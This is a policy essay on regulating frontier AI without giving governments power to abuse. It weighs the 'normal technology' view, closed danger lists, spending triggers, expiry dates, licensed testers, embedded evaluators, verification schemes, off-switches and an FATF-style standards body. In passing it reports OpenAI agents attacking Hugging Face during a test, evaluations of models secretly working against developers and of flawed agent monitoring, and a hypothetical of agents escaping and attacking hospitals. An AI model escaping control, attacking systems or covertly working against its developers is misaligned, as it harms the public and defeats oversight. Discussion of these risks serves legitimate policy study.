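Tabarrok's case is weakest where he compares governments with companies. When a reader objected that firms think only about the next quarter, he answered that a retiring farmer will not ruin the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. But a company's share price reflects harm to strangers only if the company expects to pay for it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that care only about their own profits may race even when a disaster would end those profits. Poor incentives in government are a good reason to limit officials' power, but they do not improve companies' incentives.

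### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather prepare society for AI's dangers than restrict who can build it. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to do so. The essay rejects the idea of a sudden takeoff. It argues that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that people will remain in control of AI.

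"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, limiting it to a few trusted developers would do more harm than good. The limits would concentrate the market and give everyone the same weak points, just as computer worms in the 2000s spread widely because so many machines ran Windows. Only researchers at a few companies would have the access they need for safety research. The limits would also become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper.

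Resilience is the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. A government might screen orders for synthetic DNA, or pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids. Such measures help whether or not superintelligence is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some other resilience measures, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They cautiously recommend those measures for now, and want governments to be ready to change course.

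The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he argues that AI develops dangerous abilities even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* replies to his essay. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. A law like the one Amodei proposes would mostly fit the first two descriptions but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it.

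Critics of government power to restrict AI fear that the restrictions would keep expanding. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would soon have to restrict open models too, and then perhaps the movement of researchers. The critics ask supporters of such powers where the restrictions would end. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. The government later gave way, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

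Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience also has a poor record. It requires many agencies and organisations to spend money and work together, which the US government does badly. Even transparency and auditing, which both camps support, had not led to concrete federal action by May 2026.

### Has 2026 weakened the "normal technology" view?

Amodei considers Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proof that AI now matters to national security because it is so good at finding software flaws. He expects biological dangers to follow, and perhaps AI systems that act on their own against human interests. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about the labour market in 2035, but thinks the more important question is whether AI will change human life more than any earlier technology.

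Mythos Preview also provides evidence for resilience. Anthropic first released it only to selected partners, and *2028* reports that the Firefox browser's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But defenders had this head start because access was restricted. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release can give defenders time. They mainly object to restrictions meant to keep a capability out of circulation permanently.

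The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with their view. The 2025 essay argues that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection. The AI expert Jerry Kaplan still sees no threat to humanity. When Mounk pressed him on the attack in a September interview, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan put the danger of extinction by AI on a level with that of an alien landing.

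Much now depends on recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework in July but said it holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Amodei thinks that process has begun. An August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* concludes from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The "unless and until" condition is sensible, but if the pattern breaks within months, a government that waits for clear evidence may not have time to build the means to respond.

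### What the test leaves out

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10%, and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called this "not unreasonable". The article objects that the public defers to such numbers because they come from people who build AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the numbers vary so much because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of earlier ones, and poker players can calculate their odds.

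That is a good reason to distrust any single result of the test. Governments still have to decide, since leaving AI unregulated also rests on a guess. The test can at least show which guess matters. In the first example, if the regime raised the risk of tyranny by one point instead of two, it would be worth adopting as long as tyranny was less than four times as bad as catastrophe. If it raised the risk by four points, it would be worth adopting only if tyranny was less bad than catastrophe.

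Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Better estimates would not answer this objection, and the test, which counts only outcomes, gives it no weight.

The test also treats the two dangers as separate, although they can increase or decrease together. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the work of Davidson and colleagues, argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and could not easily use people to keep it in check, so a coup would make it easier for AI with harmful aims to take over. If so, the test undervalues measures that prevent coups, because they reduce both risks.

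Preventing catastrophe can increase the chance of tyranny even if the regime commits no abuse, because humanity survives in more futures. Suppose one in ten of those futures ends in tyranny. Reducing the chance of extinction from 80% to 40% would then raise the overall chance of tyranny from 2% to 6%.

Finally, the test doesn't reflect that extinction is permanent, while voters or courts can sometimes end an abuse of power. If they could later end half of the abuses in the first example, the risk of lasting tyranny would rise by only one point, and the regulatory regime would look twice as good.

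Some writers therefore prefer to keep options open. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) advises governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours measures that have little downside or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous, and rejects any new apparatus that officials or companies would probably misuse.

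But waiting can also have irreversible consequences. A developer may publish a dangerous model's weights in the meantime, or gain so large a lead that a new agency could not restrain it.

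## Designing rules that give regulators less power to abuse

A regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model can also stop a harmless one whose maker has annoyed the government. Legislators can make this harder by narrowing the grounds on which officials may act and requiring them to rely on evidence they don't control. Most of these safeguards also restrict regulators acting in good faith.

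### Closed lists of dangers

A closed list limits officials to acting on the dangers it names. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed that the government could block a model's release only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism but did not specify its form.

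Such a list would stop an official from blocking a model for criticising the president's tariffs, as Patel fears could happen. But a single vague entry could restore that power. By November, Amodei's subjects for testing included "national security", the ground on which the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. A hostile official could fit almost any complaint under that heading. Legislators would do better to leave it out or define it as precisely as California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk.

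A list of specific dangers may omit new ones, and legislators often guess badly about technology. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives examples of rules that were too narrow or too broad. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the Soviet Union planned missiles that would come down before completing an orbit. An American computer-crime law, read literally, made it a crime to break a website's terms of service. Courts eventually narrowed the law, but only after prosecutors had charged several people. The article recommends reviewing such rules often and stating their purpose in the text. A stated purpose would also help a judge recognise when officials had used a power for something else.

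A law can also deny the agency authority over what models say, which blocks the kind of control that China's approval tests allow. The law would need an exception for dangerous text, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. Officials could then test a model's answers for the dangers listed in the law, but not for its views on public affairs. The agency could not act against mass persuasion, even if a company used its models to manipulate voters. Election and fraud laws would have to deal with that.

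### Rules for the largest developers

Governments can regulate AI models, the ways people use them, or the companies that develop them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating the companies. Ball had earlier warned that a regulator of AI models would drift into politics.

Rules on how AI is used affect the most people. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required businesses to write impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or similar opportunities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might have covered a business that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Officials enforcing such a law could choose which of millions of harmless acts to pursue.

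Rules based on a model's training compute cover fewer people but depend on disputed measurements. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released that month that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Compute is also hard to count, because someone has to decide whether to include the operations that generate training data or repeat a failed run. A company near the threshold will prefer the lower count, which gives regulators a reason to investigate how it trains its models. Unclear rules also make it easier for an official who is looking for a violation to find one.

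The sample law in the Carnegie paper would instead cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Covered developers might have to report regularly on new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their systems, so nobody would need to define when a modified model counts as new. METR tried a voluntary version of this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed companies instead of individual models, though the companies approved which confidential information METR could disclose.

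A spending trigger keeps start-ups, universities and individuals out of the agency's reach, so officials have fewer people to harass. It gives less protection to the companies it covers, because the rules could extend to their security, staff vetting and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this breadth an advantage, since a stolen training method or a saboteur on the staff may be as dangerous as a model. But it also gives a hostile official more places to look for faults.

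A developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat such companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to a second objection, that the law won't cover smaller developers if dangerous abilities spread to them. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

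That problem could arrive quickly. Epoch AI's best guess is that compute requirements fall tenfold a year. If the cost of reproducing a model's abilities falls as fast, then a year later another company could match a $2 billion model for $200 million, far below the trigger.

### Expiry dates and court review

An expiry date ends a power unless legislators renew it, so officials have to defend their record to keep it. This depends heavily on the public knowing how officials use the power. Congress renewed the legal provision behind the American phone-records programme several times while the public did not know how the National Security Agency was using it. After Snowden's leak, the provision's next expiry date, in June 2015, forced the vote that ended the bulk collection of phone records.

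Expiry dates have drawbacks. Finke notes that a known end date lets everyone with a stake in an AI agreement concentrate their influence on a single decision. A national law could also lapse because Congress was deadlocked, even if the danger was as great as ever. Legislators could limit the damage by setting expiry dates only for the power to block models and making disclosure duties, which are hard to abuse, permanent.

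The right to leave a treaty serves a similar purpose. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that two scholars compared.

Court review lets a developer ask a judge to overturn an order. How much it helps depends on what the judge may examine, as the conflicting rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon showed. Legislators could set a deadline for the ruling and tell judges to decide for themselves whether the evidence supports an order, instead of asking only whether the official's view was reasonable. But a court that demands strong evidence may allow the release of a model whose danger is likely but unproven, since regulators can't cite past cases of a catastrophe that has never happened.

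### Licensed testers

Amodei's June proposal would let the government test models itself or license private organisations to do it. If officials can block a model only after a licensed private tester has found an unacceptable risk, they need the cooperation of someone outside the government.

In July, Hassabis proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body led by the United States. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), he wants to model it on the American financial industry's regulator, a private organisation funded by brokerage firms and supervised by a government commission. The president would have less control over such a body than over a government department, but AI companies would have more influence over it.

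Testers that a company chooses and pays have a reason to be lenient, and testers who depend on a government licence have a reason to find what officials want. Assigning testers at random, as Anthropic has suggested, makes it harder for companies or officials to pick a friendly one. But officials could still license only sympathetic testers, so courts would also need to review licensing decisions.

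### Embedded evaluators in 2026

Embedded evaluators can see how a company behaves between releases. Their reports could contradict an official who exaggerated a danger or a company that hid one. No American law requires companies to admit such evaluators, so in 2026 the companies negotiated the terms of access themselves.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety information, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Independent evaluators can instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

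Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. METR (2026) had already judged Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including their scope and the reasons for them, in its review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

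Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI began with a trial from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and another research group, Redwood Research, each sent one person to look for weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own, as Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

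On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
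| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | One training run; the two sides have not settled the scope of a second, broader assessment |
| **Transluce** | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

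OpenAI can ask assessors to redact confidential information and to delay publication. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for one assessor, Apollo, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

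Critics consider this much less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge.

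OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz accepts that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying. Still, the critics are right about the promise, because on these terms an assessor could discover that one of OpenAI's tests is poor but would have little chance of finding something the company wanted to hide. METR's terms at Anthropic are much better, though just as voluntary. METR also takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that they have given it access and free use of their models.

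Full access would also create a political risk, because a government could order evaluators to hand over the employee messages they had read. A law that required companies to give evaluators access should therefore protect the evaluators' notes, except for evidence of a listed danger. Anthropic keeps customer data off limits, so officials cannot use METR to find out what people ask Claude.

### Checks that keep secrets, and switches with several keys

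A treaty would expose companies to foreign governments as well as their own. A privacy-preserving check is meant to show inspectors whether a developer has complied and as little else as possible. In one version, inspectors rerun a data centre's recorded jobs without seeing them:

1. The operator gives inspectors a hash of each job's record. A hash is a short code calculated from the record. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the record from it or change the record without changing the code.
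2. Inspectors choose some of the jobs at random.
3. A sealed computer that both sides have examined checks these records against their hashes and reruns the jobs.
4. The computer reports only whether each job matched its record and how many operations it used. It then erases the code and data.

If the operator has falsified 1% of the records, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one falsified record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors could not use this check to steal a rival's methods or to learn who was using AI for what. But the US and Chinese governments still have no computer that they both trust to run it. The check is also limited to the questions built into it, so it could expose a training run above the limit but not a small experiment with a dangerous new method.

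The off-switch designs Finke mentions, in which any party can withhold its key, make breakout difficult but also let one hostile government switch off everyone else's data centres. A milder design would require several states to agree to a shutdown.

Suppose five states hold keys. Each has a 10% chance of supporting a shutdown for political reasons, and an 80% chance of agreeing in time to a justified one. If they decide independently, the results are:

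| States that must agree | Chance of a political shutdown | Chance that a justified shutdown succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 8% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three of the five keys looks like a good compromise only if the states decide independently, and allies don't. If three of the five always followed the same leader, the chance of a political shutdown would rise from 0.9% to 10%, and a justified shutdown would succeed only 80% of the time. Choosing states that decide independently therefore matters as much as choosing the number of keys.

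### Trager's standards body

Robert Trager, who helped develop two of the race models described earlier, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026) proposes an international standards body that governments could set up within months. Like an earlier version by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), the plan would certify countries instead of companies.

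His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are effective, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Members must examine transactions with blacklisted countries more closely, and many banks stop doing business there. The FATF has grown from 16 to 40 members, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

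An AI body would work in much the same way. Its standards might require countries to ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks, make developers accept outside evaluation, and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision. Members could refuse to buy AI services from countries with poor regulation, or to sell chips to them. For example, the Netherlands could withhold its chip-printing machines, and South Korea could withhold its memory chips. The body would check countries' published laws and collect data from cloud companies and developers.

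Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating FATF standards, made a similar case in Fortune (2026). She calls the system far from perfect but says it has changed behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty ratification.

This design would create no international police force or worldwide watchlist of researchers. Each country would still run its own regulator, which limits the damage if one becomes political. But the body could confirm that a country had passed the right law and still miss a secret project there. Its sanctions would be weakest against the two countries that matter most, because a group of American allies would hesitate to blacklist the United States.

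Governments can also use international standards to justify repression at home. Turkey cited the FATF's standards when it passed a law in December 2020 that let the interior minister suspend charity leaders facing terrorism charges. A government could claim that an AI standard required it to restrict a critic's model. Publishing narrow standards would make such a claim easier to refute.

### A hostile government against a critical developer

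Suppose Congress creates a licensing agency with all the national safeguards described above. The chief executive of a large developer then criticises the president's handling of a war, and the White House asks the agency's head to keep the company's next model off the market.

Officials complain that the model gives biased answers about the war, but they can't use this as a pretext to act against the company, because the agency has no authority over a model's opinions and bias is not on the list of dangers. The spending trigger doesn't protect the company, because it is one of the largest developers.

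Officials turn to cybersecurity, which is on the list. Every frontier model can find software flaws, so officials can truthfully call this one dangerous. But they still need a tester's finding, and the tester reports that the model is no more dangerous than two rival models the agency has approved. The head of the agency threatens to take away the tester's licence. If the tester gives in, the evaluators embedded at the company can publish a different result, unless the government manages to classify their report, which their contract with the company would not prevent.

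An agency may find it easier to delay a decision indefinitely than to refuse approval. It can keep asking for tests and documents without ever issuing a refusal that a court could overturn. If the model would earn $300 million a month, a six-month delay would cost the company $1.8 billion. None of the safeguards so far prevents this, so the law would also need a deadline, after which the company could release the model unless the agency had issued an order with reasons.

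With a deadline, the agency has to put its case in writing. The company appeals and shows the court its rivals' test results. It has a good chance of winning, because the agency cannot explain why it treated equal risks differently. Even if it wins, the company has lost time, and other executives may decide to keep quiet. The expiry date comes too late for this company, and a Congress controlled by the president's party might renew the agency's powers.

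Officials who lose can also bypass the agency by using other laws, as the government did with procurement and export-control law in 2026. A licensing law's safeguards would not apply to those actions, so Congress would have to add similar limits to the older laws. Trager's standards body would be little help, because it would see that the licensing law was well written and probably approve it.

### Responding to an emergency

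Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test and begin attacking hospitals, and officials need to act within hours. The ban on judging a model's opinions would not slow them down, nor would the closed list, because it includes loss of control. The expiry date would matter only if the agency's powers had just lapsed. The spending trigger would be an obstacle if the agents belonged to a small company.

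Requiring a tester's finding would be much too slow in an emergency. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring system alone. Waiting for a judge's permission could also cause delays, as could finding three governments willing to approve. A standards body could help prevent the next emergency but not stop the current one, since even the FATF, which Trager praises for its speed, took weeks to adopt new rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

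Embedded evaluators could speed up the response because they would already know the company's systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside researchers initially got two days on site at OpenAI, and eventually six in total. Mother Jones reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

Legislators could allow a short emergency order without a tester's finding or a judge's approval. The agency would have to give its reasons to a court at once. The order would lapse after 14 days unless a tester confirmed the danger and the court agreed, and the agency could not issue another on the same facts. The power should cover only systems already running, because an unreleased model that nobody is using can go through the normal procedure. Officials would then have no excuse to block a critic's new model with an emergency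 order.

A hostile government could still use the emergency power once against a model already on sale. The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 lasted 18 days, so a 14-day limit would have ended it only four days earlier. A shorter limit would reduce the harm to the company, but testers would struggle to determine within a few days whether the model was safe to switch back on.
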